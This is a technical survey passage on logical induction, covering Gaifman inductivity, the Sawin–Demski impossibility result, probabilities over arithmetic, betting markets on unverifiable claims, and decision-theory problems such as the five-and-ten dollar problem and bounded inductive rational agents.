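Kusum obtains a finite-time bound for the same kind of partial knowledge, using a version of Solomonoff's method. Solomonoff's original guarantees assume that a program could generate the whole stream, including the odd bits. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary form of his predictor can fail to learn the repeating bits, though a normalised form learns them. Kusum's own argument compares a predictor with a hypothesis that uses the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and assigns probability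 1 to the repetition at the even bits. The two can differ only at the even bits, where the predictor's total disadvantage is at most the number of bits needed to describe the change, plus a constant.

If that total were 100 bits, the predictor could give the repeating bit a probability of 50% or less at no more than 100 places in the stream, because each such place adds at least one bit to the total. The bound holds no matter how the odd bits arise.

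Kusum's predictor has to consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases to avoid contradictions. An ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the answers of a suitable oracle, but it may be unable to compute how close its current guesses are.

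## Generalisations over infinitely many cases

Desideratum 13, Gaifman inductivity, is the only one of the seventeen that Garrabrant and colleagues list as impossible. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a universal generalisation should approach certainty as the confirmed cases approach all the cases. The generalisations in question have the form "for every number x, F(x)", where a program can check F for any particular x. Examples are Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the claim that the slow program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input.

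Gaifman inductivity requires a reasoner's beliefs, in the limit, to assign probability 1 to every true universal generalisation. Logical inductors do not meet this requirement, although it sounds modest. If a universal generalisation is true, Peano arithmetic proves every case of it by calculation, so a reasoner with unlimited time would confirm them all.

### Sure of each case but not of the rule

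A theory is consistent if no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a universal generalisation, because it means that for every n, no proof of n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. A program can check any particular n by going through the finitely many strings of n or fewer symbols.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor becomes confident in the individual cases long before anyone could check them. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof in arithmetic of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches $1 as n increases. This follows from provability induction, because each of these claims is then a theorem.

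A much simpler rule, treating every theory as consistent until someone finds a contradiction, would also pass this test. The inductor does better than that rule on inconsistent theories. If a fast program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's price for "theory n is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1, even when the shortest contradiction takes far longer to find. For consistent theories stronger than Peano arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, its day-n price for "no proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction" also approaches $1.

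Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and it does not prove its own inconsistency either. By the non-dogmatism theorem, the price of the generalisation "Peano arithmetic is consistent" may therefore settle at 60 cents or at 99 cents, but not at $1.

The remaining doubt comes from non-standard numbers. The Peano axioms hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also for larger structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond all of these. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers encodes something that counts, inside the structure, as a proof of a contradiction. The length of this proof is not an ordinary number, so checking ordinary cases never finds it. The deductive process never releases anything that rules out these structures, so the inductor always gives them some probability.

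No reasoner, computable or not, can satisfy both this strong form of non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is true but unprovable, so non-dogmatism requires its limit probability to be below 1, while Gaifman inductivity requires it to be exactly 1. This conflict would be a weak justification for logical induction's lack of Gaifman inductivity if a better compromise existed. One possibility is to require only that no true sentence end up with probability 0, which would still allow a reasoner to become certain that arithmetic is consistent.

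### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in July 2013 that no computable method can achieve this compromise. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), which released their result, a computable method that becomes certain of true universal generalisations (Π1 sentences), and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limit probabilities to some short true sentences at the next level of complexity, Π2. Π2 sentences have the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y)". For example, "the decimal expansion of π contains infinitely many 7s" is a Π2 sentence because it means that for every position there is a later position with a 7.

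A self-referential sentence shows how this happens. Suppose that a program calculates a method's prices day by day, that every price settles to a limit, and that the method is Gaifman inductive. Let G be the sentence "for every day m, there is a later day on which G costs less than 1 cent".

1. If G is false, there is some day m after which G never costs less than 1 cent.
2. "After day m, G never costs less than 1 cent" is then a true universal generalisation, since anyone can check a given day by running the program. Its limit probability is 1.
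3. That generalisation contradicts G, so G must have limit probability 0. This step needs only a weak form of coherence: if one sentence is certain, a sentence that provably conflicts with it gets probability 0.
4. But by step 1, the price of G stays at 1 cent or more, so its limit cannot be 0.

G is therefore true. Its price is below 1 cent on infinitely many days, so its limit price is at most 1 cent. This means the method assigns a true sentence a probability of at most 1% in the limit.

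Replacing "1 cent" with "any positive amount, however small" gives a true sentence Z whose limit probability is exactly 0, which violates even the weaker version of non-dogmatism. Step 2 requires the prices to be computable. Without a program for the prices, a calculation could not check the individual cases of "G never costs less than 1 cent after day m".

The argument fails at step 2 for a logical inductor, because the inductor does not become certain of every true generalisation. Z is false for a logical inductor. If Z were true, the price of Z would tend to 0 even though Peano arithmetic could never refute Z, which would contradict the non-dogmatism theorem. So the price of Z stays above some positive amount forever. The inductor never becomes certain of this true generalisation, because if it did, coherence would make the price of Z tend to 0.

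A simple program can converge to the correct probability for every universal generalisation by giving each one probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and 0 afterwards. It is harder to extend these probabilities to Π2 sentences without incoherence or unjustified certainty.

### Less than certainty does not help

Garrabrant and colleagues also state that full coherence in the limit, computable approximability and Gaifman inductivity are incompatible even without non-dogmatism. A variation on the argument shows this, and shows that they would remain incompatible if we asked for a little less than certainty. Suppose a method's limit beliefs are fully coherent and give more than 60% to every true universal generalisation.

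A day is a ceiling day for a sentence R if R never costs more than 60 cents from then on, and a floor day if R never costs less than 40 cents from then on. The price of R settles, so R must have a ceiling day, a floor day, or both. Let R be the sentence "R has a ceiling day, and no floor day comes before the first ceiling day".

If R is true, let m be its first ceiling day. "R never costs more than 60 cents from day m on" is a true universal generalisation, so it gets more than 60%. A finite calculation confirms that no earlier day was a floor day, because each was followed by a price below 40 cents. Together these facts imply R, so R also gets more than 60%. This is impossible, because its price never rises above 60 cents after day m. If R is false, a floor day comes before any ceiling day. The same reasoning then gives "not R" more than 60%, so R gets less than 40%. This is also impossible,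 because its price never falls below 40 cents after that floor day.

The argument also works with any figure above 50% in place of 60%, so every computable method with coherent limits ends up assigning some true universal generalisations a probability barely above 50%, or lower. These generalisations are contrived sentences about the method's own prices, and the argument does not show that the method must be unsure about anything a mathematician would ask.

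### Which failure belongs to logical induction

The lack of Gaifman inductivity is not a fair objection to logical induction, because every coherent alternative that a computer can approximate also lacks it.

The doubt about the consistency of arithmetic in particular is easier to avoid. Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic can add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to the axioms, and a logical inductor for the enlarged theory will give this claim a probability that approaches 1. But the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the same doubt arises about that theory, and about each further theory made this way. No program can list all the true universal generalisations without also listing some false ones, so no set of axioms that a program can list will prove all the true ones and no false ones.

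A more specific complaint is that the criterion does little to make the limit probability high. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about trusting individual cases does not make the limit probability of consistency "particularly high". The theorems do not rule out an inductor that is nearly certain that any given search will find no contradiction in arithmetic, yet settles at 1% on "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

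This matters because the 2016 paper began with mathematicians' confidence in unproved conjectures. A long run of confirmed cases is one of the most familiar kinds of evidence for a conjecture like Goldbach's, and people take it to support the conjecture itself, not just the next case. Logical induction explains well why the next case should seem likely, but it has no theorem showing that the probability it assigns to the conjecture rises as cases are confirmed, or by how much. The Sawin–Demski theorem excludes a rule that works for every generalisation, but not a useful rule for many ordinary ones.

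### Keeping the property and giving up the computer

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, instead wanted probabilities that could confirm universal claims. They used higher-order logic, which can express statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects. In their standard example, an agent has seen n ravens, all black, and has to decide how strongly to believe that every raven is black.

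By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr(all black | first n black) = Pr(all black) / Pr(first n black).

If the agent initially gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 10%, and its initial probability that the first n ravens are all black falls from 50% to 20% to 11% as n grows, then its belief in the generalisation after seeing n black ravens rises from 20% to 50% to 91%. This belief tends to certainty exactly when the initial probability of "all ravens are black" is above zero and the initial probability that the first n are all black tends to that same value.

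An agent that starts by treating each raven as an independent coin toss fails this test. Its probability that the first n ravens are black is 2^(−n), which tends to 0, so it gives the generalisation probability 0, and no observation can change that. After a million black ravens it would still give the next one a 50% chance of being black, and would still be certain that a raven of another colour exists. Hutter and colleagues find that the same thing can happen whenever the designer spreads probability over individual cases and ignores generalisations. The prior has to take generalisations into account even if the agent only needs to predict the next raven.

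They prove that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for confirming every universal claim that could be true in a suitable structure. A structure is suitable if every generalisation that fails in it fails for something the language can name. In arithmetic, this means that no generalisation can fail only for non-standard numbers. The first condition, now known as the Gaifman condition, is that the probability of "for every x, F(x)" equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases all hold. It applies to generalisations of any complexity, so it is much stronger than desideratum 13. The second condition is that every sentence true in some suitable structure gets a positive probability, which is a weaker kind of non-dogmatism than logical inductors have.

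A simple way to construct such probabilities is to list all the sentences that are true in at least one suitable structure and, for the ith sentence, choose one structure that makes it true. That structure gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true.

No program can carry this out, because no algorithm can decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues describe how an agent might use the probabilities, but they call the agent "fictitious" and leave open how to approximate it. No program's guesses can converge to such probabilities, by the Sawin–Demski theorem. Their work still usefully describes what ideal confirmation of generalisations would involve. It is less helpful as an account of logical uncertainty, because a reasoner that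 satisfies the Gaifman condition and accepts the Peano axioms has no uncertainty left about arithmetic.

### Rich languages and accessible probabilities

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this last point in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They consider two requirements the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which means it must at least include arithmetic. Its probabilities should also be accessible, and ideally computable.

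Suppose a probability assignment gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, obeys the usual addition rule and satisfies the Gaifman condition. If calculation can settle each case of a universal generalisation, the Gaifman condition gives the generalisation probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Sentences like "some digit of π after position m is a 7" therefore get probability 1 or 0 for every m, and applying the condition again does the same for "π contains infinitely many 7s". Repeating this for more and more complex sentences gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0, before the reasoner has observed anything.

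Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic. So these probabilities cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic, let alone computed. Mercier and colleagues also show that many theories of inductive reasoning have this problem even though they don't mention the Gaifman condition. These theories assume that every possible structure contains the same objects and that each object has a name, which implies the condition.

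The natural solution is to drop the condition and require certainty only about what Peano arithmetic proves, which is what Garrabrant and colleagues call coherence. Mercier and colleagues construct such probabilities by going through all sentences in order and accepting each one unless it contradicts what they have already accepted. This gives a complete theory, in which every sentence has probability 1 or 0. Mixing several of these theories gives intermediate probabilities that evidence can change.

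The resulting probability assignment is definable and "limit computable", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right probability but cannot indicate when a guess is close. They prove that no assignment of this kind can be closer to computable. In particular, no program's guesses can approach all the probabilities from below, which would have made each guess a guaranteed minimum. If they could, a program could build a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic by going through the sentences and always choosing a side with positive probability. Gödel's theorem rules that out.

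The limit beliefs P∞ fit Mercier and colleagues' description exactly, although their paper does not discuss logical induction. P∞ is coherent and limit computable, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that no program can approximate it from below. A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because those prices are not yet coherent; on day 1,000, for example, many theorems are still priced below $1.

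At the end of the 2026 paper, Mercier and colleagues come close to asking for something like logical induction. They say they do not know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggest allowing "impossible worlds" that may be inconsistent. Logical induction's plausible worlds are of this kind, since they may conflict with theorems nobody has proved yet.

However, Mercier and colleagues' criticism of limit-computable probabilities also applies to P∞. Scientists rely on statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples because they know roughly how fast the error shrinks. Probabilities that converge at an unknown rate give no such assurance, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". If logical induction answers Putnam, it must do so through its daily prices, even though they lack finite-time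 guarantees.

### Prices on bets that nothing will settle

Suppose the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles at 60 cents. The other 40 cents measure how much weight the limit beliefs give to completions of the theory in which the proof of a contradiction has non-standard length. They do not represent a 40% chance that somebody will find a contradiction, because the inductor assigns almost no probability to a contradiction in any number of symbols that a query could specify.

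The weight on non-standard structures is useful because it lets the inductor reason from the assumption that arithmetic is inconsistent, which is false but which the axioms do not refute. But a person who cares only about the ordinary numbers will think that all 40 cents are misplaced, because the price does not measure how likely the sentence is to be true of those numbers. No list of axioms that a program can produce would exclude every non-standard structure.

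In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) look for bets that would answer the intended question. Some claims are easy to bet on. A share in "Bob will die" can pay $1 when Bob dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 at once, and the holder must return it if Bob dies. The second kind of bet also works for universal generalisations. Neither kind works for "π contains infinitely many 7s", because no finite number of digits can prove or refute it.

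Logical induction has drawn three complaints. The first is that it does not use the connection between "there is an x such that F(x)" and its individual cases. The second is that it takes a formal theory as given and does not explain why anyone should trust that theory. The third is that it does not extend easily to claims outside formal logic. The first complaint needs qualifying, because the limit beliefs always give an existential claim at least as much probability as each of its cases. They do not satisfy the Gaifman condition, but no coherent method that a computer can approximate does.

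A simple scheme would value each share daily by checking its sentence on the numbers up to that day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the counterexample "there is an x that is at least as large as every y". On day 100, the number 100 is at least as large as every number up to 100, and the same reasoning applies on any other day. The share would therefore always be worth $1, although the sentence is false.

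More generally, they prove that no computable scheme can assign every Σ4 and Π4 sentence a daily value that tends to $1 if the sentence is true and to $0 if it is false. These sentences have four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", starting with "there is" for Σ4 and "for every" for Π4. Saying that a computable value tends to $1 takes only three layers: for every margin, there is a day such that on every later day the value is within that margin of $1. If such a scheme existed, three layers could always express what four can, which a version of Tarski's theorem rules out. The same argument excludes schemes that reward forecasters based on the logarithm of their stated probability.

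The trouble begins with two layers of quantifiers. Let D be the Π2 sentence "for every day, there is a later day on which the scheme values D below 50 cents". If D is true, its value falls below 50 cents infinitely often and so cannot tend to $1. If D is false, its value eventually stays at 50 cents or more and so cannot tend to 0.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore replace fixed payments with a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier. A share in a sentence entitles its holder to play as Verifier. For "π contains infinitely many 7s", the Falsifier names a finite set of positions. The Verifier must answer with later positions that include a 7 after each position the Falsifier named. A calculation then settles who gets the dollar. In their market, every trader is also a player, and prices balance the demand to play for a sentence with the demand to play against it.

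The paper's main theorem is that the price of a sentence tends to $1 if some computable strategy for the Verifier beats every computable strategy for the Falsifier. If neither side has such a strategy, the price still converges. The paper leaves open what the limit means in that case, except that the limits do not form an ordinary probability distribution.

This theorem cannot be correct as it stands. For Π2 sentences, one side always has a winning computable strategy. If the sentence is true, the Verifier can search until it finds a suitable answer, and if it is false, the Falsifier can name a case that has no answer. The market's prices would then tend to the right value for every Π2 sentence, but D, rewritten to refer to those prices, shows that no computable prices can do this. The gap in the proof seems to be that players may pass for as long as they like, so the losing side can stall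 forever and the winner never collects. A deadline for each move would probably fix the market for universal generalisations, where the Verifier only has to wait, but it would also cut short the open-ended searches that a Verifier needs for a sentence about infinitely many 7s.

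## Using the probabilities to make decisions

Logical inductors don't reliably provide either of two things that people need to make decisions. Someone offered a bet on the 87,653rd digit of π needs a good probability for that digit soon, and has little use for probabilities for all the other sentences of arithmetic. They also need to know what each of their options would lead to.

### Choosing what to think about

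Somebody curious about Goldbach's conjecture might want LIA to concentrate on sentences that would imply or refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that there is "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations", which is why LIA fails desideratum 15. They suggest that a separate program could allocate the computing time, using a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other mathematical facts are likely to bear on the conjecture. The program might occasionally train the inductor further. This proposal was speculative, and they did not give an algorithm for it.

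The question of how much to think is older than logical induction. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage asked for a probability theory that took into account the time and effort of thinking. In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, or "type I", from a "type II" rationality that also weighs this time and effort. Weighing them can lead to a regress, since working out which calculation to run is another calculation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) leave the problem to the program's designer. Roughly, a program is boundedly optimal if it performs best among the programs a given machine can run. Such a program doesn't have to reason about its own reasoning, but finding it is usually hard, and the designer also has limited time.

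In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent a single state of mind by a family of probability functions, each tied to a different condition of choice. As the agent's attention shifts, further obvious logical facts become available to it, and the usual rule of maximising expected utility can be applied without assuming logical omniscience.

A program that allocates its own computing time would also need to estimate roughly how much computation a calculation will take. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, identifies this as a gap in logical induction, which does not usefully estimate how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. Logical induction also sets no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve.

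### Adding observations

Most decisions also depend on facts that reasoning alone can't reveal. Suppose a machine pays $1 if a coin came up heads and the 87,653rd digit of π is even. If its language includes a symbol for the coin, a single logical inductor can assign probabilities to "heads", "the digit is even" and the combination of the two.

The result of the toss can enter the market in two ways. The deductive process can output it, as it does theorems. Or the deductive process can stay unchanged, and the inductor can price each sentence on day n by its conditional probability given the first n observations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the second method yields a logical inductor for the original theory with all the observations added. However, the theorem assumes that a fast program can list the added sentences, and nobody has such a program for future coin tosses. Garrabrant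 later said this is easy to fix by changing the definition to give the deductive process and the traders access to outside facts.

Conditioning Solomonoff's predictor on the axioms of arithmetic one after another fails, though it might seem simpler. Unlike a logical inductor, the predictor gives the growing list of axioms a probability that tends to zero, so the conditional probabilities may be unreliable.

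Garrabrant took this idea further in *Universal Inductors*, a post written after the 2016 paper. A universal inductor starts with no axioms, and theories are added only by conditioning on them. Garrabrant hoped this would help with decision theory, where it is sometimes useful to reason from an earlier state of knowledge.

### Conditioning on something false

A trader can bet directly on a conditional probability, which is one price divided by another. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 6 cents and ψ costs 10 cents, so that φ has a probability of 60% given ψ. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.6 shares of ψ, which costs nothing overall. There are three possible results:

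- If ψ and φ are both true, the trader gains 40 cents.
- If ψ is true and φ is false, the trader loses 60 cents.
- If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

A conditional probability of 60% for φ given ψ works like a bet on φ at 60 cents on the dollar that is called off if ψ turns out false. When ψ is consistent with the theory, some plausible world always makes ψ true, and a trader who spots a bad conditional probability can profit in that world. When the theory refutes ψ, every such bet is eventually called off, so traders can't profit by correcting a bad conditional probability.

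The theorem that conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added doesn't help here, because that theory is contradictory. From some day on it has no plausible worlds, so a trader's plausible net worths come from only finitely many days and are bounded. Therefore no trader can exploit any market, and any prices meet the criterion.

Let ψ be "Fermat's last theorem is false", and suppose its price has fallen to a thousandth of a cent. If the price of "ψ, and non-modular elliptic curves exist" is nine-tenths of that, the inductor is 90% confident that such curves would exist if the theorem were false, which is the number theorist's answer. If it is one-tenth, the confidence is 10%. In both cases the two prices differ by less than a thousandth of a cent, so both can be almost perfectly accurate while their ratio is worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues think the answers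 are likely to be reasonable if ψ takes a long time to refute, since until then the inductor has to account for the worlds where Fermat's last theorem is false. They have not proved this, so they list desideratum 16 as unclear.

When an agent that runs a deterministic program compares its options, all but one of them are logically impossible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats the question of how to evaluate such options as central to designing dependable decision procedures.

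### Five dollars or ten

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that can take either $5, for a utility of 0.5, or $10, for a utility of 1, every day. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on each choice. It takes the $5 if the estimate for $5 is higher, and the $10 otherwise. A sensible agent would learn to take the $10, but Garrabrant proved that with some logical inductors, this agent settles on $5 forever.

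One can build such an inductor by starting with a market like LIA's and giving one trader most of the wealth. This trader uses conditional bets to hold the expected utility of taking $5 at about 0.5 and that of taking $10 at about zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its bets about the $10 are called off because the agent didn't take it. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may correctly predict that taking the $10 would bring a utility of 1, but their bets on it are called off too.

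The argument assumes that the deductive process outputs what the agent did in each decision before the agent makes the next one. If the process takes longer, the same argument works for a series of decisions spaced further apart.

Garrabrant's result is about a specially built inductor, and LIA with ordinary weights might do better. Sam Eisenstat defended studying the worst case in the comments on the post, arguing that a logical inductor's behaviour is too hard to follow in detail. The example still shows that meeting the criterion is not enough to make conditional probabilities safe to act on.

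Eisenstat also pointed out that this agent is easy to fix. The theory can quickly prove "if I take the $10, my utility is 1". If the inductor's prices obeyed simple logical relations from the start and gave proved sentences probability 1, then "I take the $10 and my utility is 1" would have the same price as "I take the $10". As long as that price is above zero, the conditional probability is 100%. But an agent that can prove what each action leads to hardly needs an inductor. The harder cases are those where the agent can't find such proofs and has to generalise from experience. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to what an agent should believe about such unproved claims.

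### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try the $10 occasionally. Garrabrant considers an agent with a small threshold ε, say 1%. If the inductor assigns less than a 1% probability to the agent taking the $10, the agent takes it, and likewise for the $5. Otherwise it compares expected utilities as before. The agent now never stops taking either action entirely, so bets about both keep paying out. The wealthy trader starts to lose money, and in the long run the agent takes the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

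A commenter asked whether the market could do this by itself, with extra traders that keep the probability of each action above ε. Eisenstat answered that this would not be enough, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes.

Exploration is risky. If an agent makes a thousand decisions, each with a 1% chance of forcing it to take a bad action, it will take about ten bad actions, and one of them could be a disaster.

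Garrabrant thinks another problem is worse. An agent may now take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule was triggered, and the action can have different consequences in the two cases. Suppose the agent's daily score is the number of dollars it takes plus 100 times the probability that the inductor gave to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would score about 105, while one that reliably took the $10 would score about 10.

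The inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so that probability is the same whichever action a forced exploration selects. Each time the agent explores, it therefore finds that taking the $10 is worth 5 points more. It learns to take the $10 almost always, and the inductor learns to predict this. With ε at 1%, the agent earns about 11 points a day, when it would have earned about 104 by taking the $5 on 99% of days.

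The agent makes the same mistake in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. Even if the agent begins by cooperating, its forced defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so they score better than cooperating. The agent therefore learns to defect, which the opponent learns to predict.

### Choosing as if the calculation were still to come

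Garrabrant calls the failure described above "untaken actions are not observable". The other obstacle in the 2017 post is that a logical inductor cannot be updateless about computations. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned the facts of its situation.

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100 only if you would have paid after heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying just loses you $10. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average.

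In Garrabrant's version, the agent again chooses between 5 and 10 points each day. It also knows a random bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A more powerful predictor does not know b. When b is 1, the agent gets a bonus equal to 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking 5 when b is 0.

| Policy | Points when b = 0 | Points when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
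| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if b = 0, 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that learns from a logical inductor ends up with the worse policy. When b is 0, no bonus is available, so it takes 10. When b is 1, it can't affect what it would have done if b had been 0. Garrabrant compares the better policy to poker, and to people who keep quiet even when they have no secret, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have one. Because of this failure, the agent would choose, before learning b, to change its own program so that it takes 5 whenever b is 0.

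A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by using its prior to choose a whole policy. If b is instead the parity of a distant digit of π, the agent would have to use the beliefs it held before it calculated the digit. A logical inductor has such beliefs in the form of its prices on an early day, but the logical induction criterion allows those prices to be nonsense.

Universal inductors were meant to provide a better starting point. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that one such construction fails because it makes an agent updateless about which logical theory it is in rather than about computations. The two differ because an agent can know exactly which axioms hold without having worked out a given digit of π.

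Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), returned to the problem in *UDT1.01*, a ten-part series that adapts updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. The series distinguishes observations that an agent could plan for from those for which it had no plan. In one part, Appel replaces the inductor's daily list of prices with a "logical inductor in query mode", an algorithm that answers questions from the agent's future self. The time allowed for a question about the nth digit of π might grow in proportion to n or n². Appel's decision rule also separates an action's ordinary effects from its effects on other branches, such as what a predictor does when b is 1. The agent has a limited budget for acting on effects on other branches, so ordinary effects determine most decisions.

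Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, want to show that an updateless agent would not want to rewrite itself. They prove some results for agents with ordinary probabilities, then sketch what logical uncertainty would require. The first difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs make a terrible prior. They respond that an updateless agent should often behave as if it had updated anyway. Their example is a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always pay. They would like an agent to treat its own calculations the same way,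 relying on its early beliefs only when it has a reason to.

It is not obvious what counts as an observation when an agent only thinks for longer. One proposal is to use the agent's complete list of current beliefs. But a sentence stating all of a logical inductor's prices today is far longer than any sentence it prices today, so the inductor has no considered probability for it. In unpublished work, Eisenstat starts with an inductor whose daily prices obey the finite laws of probability, then adds rules for sentences too large for the market to have priced. With suitable rules, each day's change in beliefs is an ordinary Bayesian update.

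Further conditions are needed for the agent to have sensible beliefs about the results of its own actions. One, from Martín Soto, is that anyone who believes "for every x, F(x)" to some degree should believe each case at least as strongly, including cases too large for the market to price. These conditions are conjectured to be enough. Demski and colleagues call the version of updateless decision theory that Soto and Demski obtained in 2023 "not a very good one".

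### Paying attention to promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a more complete answer to the $5 and $10 problem. Its agent faces one decision after another, each with a finite set of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. The theory doesn't define rewards for the other options, so the question of what they would have led to doesn't arise.

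For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Rival strategies, called hypotheses, also recommend an option and estimate its reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions.

- It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its actual rewards tends to zero or less.
- It covers every hypothesis in some chosen class, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate only finitely often, the agent owes it nothing. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and must have found it wanting. The rewards in those tests, minus the rewards promised, must add up to a total that falls without limit.

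The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect a utility of 1" predicts the reward correctly in every test, so its record never falls below zero, and a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. The agent's own estimate must therefore be 1 from some day on. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also tend to 1, so it takes the $10 almost always. A pessimistic hypothesis that the $10 would bring nothing has no influence, because its predicted utility is never the highest.

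The same reasoning applies to bets on π. Suppose the agent can either take a sure reward x, which varies from day to day, or receive the value of a remote binary digit of π. Following the hypothesis "take x and expect x" always earns x, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Following "bet on the digit and expect 0.49" earns more than 0.49 on average, provided that the days on which the agent tests it are unrelated to the digits. The estimates must then eventually be at least 0.49 too, and by the same argument at least 0.499, and so on. To earn as much as it estimates, the agent has to bet on the digit when x is below one half and take x when it is above. Standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit.

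Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example that no logically omniscient agent can solve. One option pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem and nothing otherwise. An agent that already knew its choice would want to make the opposite one. A BRIA learns to take the ½ almost always, because the hypothesis that recommends it predicts the reward correctly, and the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

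### An auction in place of a market

One way to build a BRIA is to auction each decision to the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its total wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that none is shut out forever.

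In the $5 and $10 problem, suppose a hypothesis that recommends the $5 keeps winning with honest bids of 0.5. The hypothesis that recommends the $10 starts with nothing, but its allowance eventually lets it bid 0.51. It wins, pays 0.51 and receives 1, which raises its wealth to about 1. It can then bid 1 every time, and the agent takes the $10 from then on. To keep the agent on the $5, a wealthy rival would have to bid more than 0.51 for a reward of 0.5 and so lose money on every decision, whereas Garrabrant's misleading trader could mislead the agent without losing money.

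The auction also shows why the agent does not overestimate. A hypothesis's wealth never becomes negative, so the winners together can't overpay by more than the total of all allowances. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) at decision n. After a million decisions the allowances add up to about 24, so the average overestimate is at most 0.000024.

This caution slows learning, but here a designer can at least calculate the tradeoff between learning speed and overestimation. With that allowance, the 20th hypothesis on the list would need over 10^170 decisions before it could bid 1 from its allowance alone. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfy the conditions of the proof and reduce the wait to about 40,000 decisions, but they raise the bound on the average overestimate after a million decisions to 0.0033.

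The auction takes slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent needs this extra time because otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never collect the evidence it needs to reject the hypothesis.

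### What a BRIA can count on

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can find an option in each decision that is guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount, a BRIA's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those amounts. This protects a BRIA against schemes to drain it of money. It also means that a BRIA learns to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large prize in an opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a smaller prize in a second box. The theorem requires the option to pay the guaranteed amount whenever the agent takes it, so it does not cover Garrabrant's example in which the predictor is no better informed than the agent.

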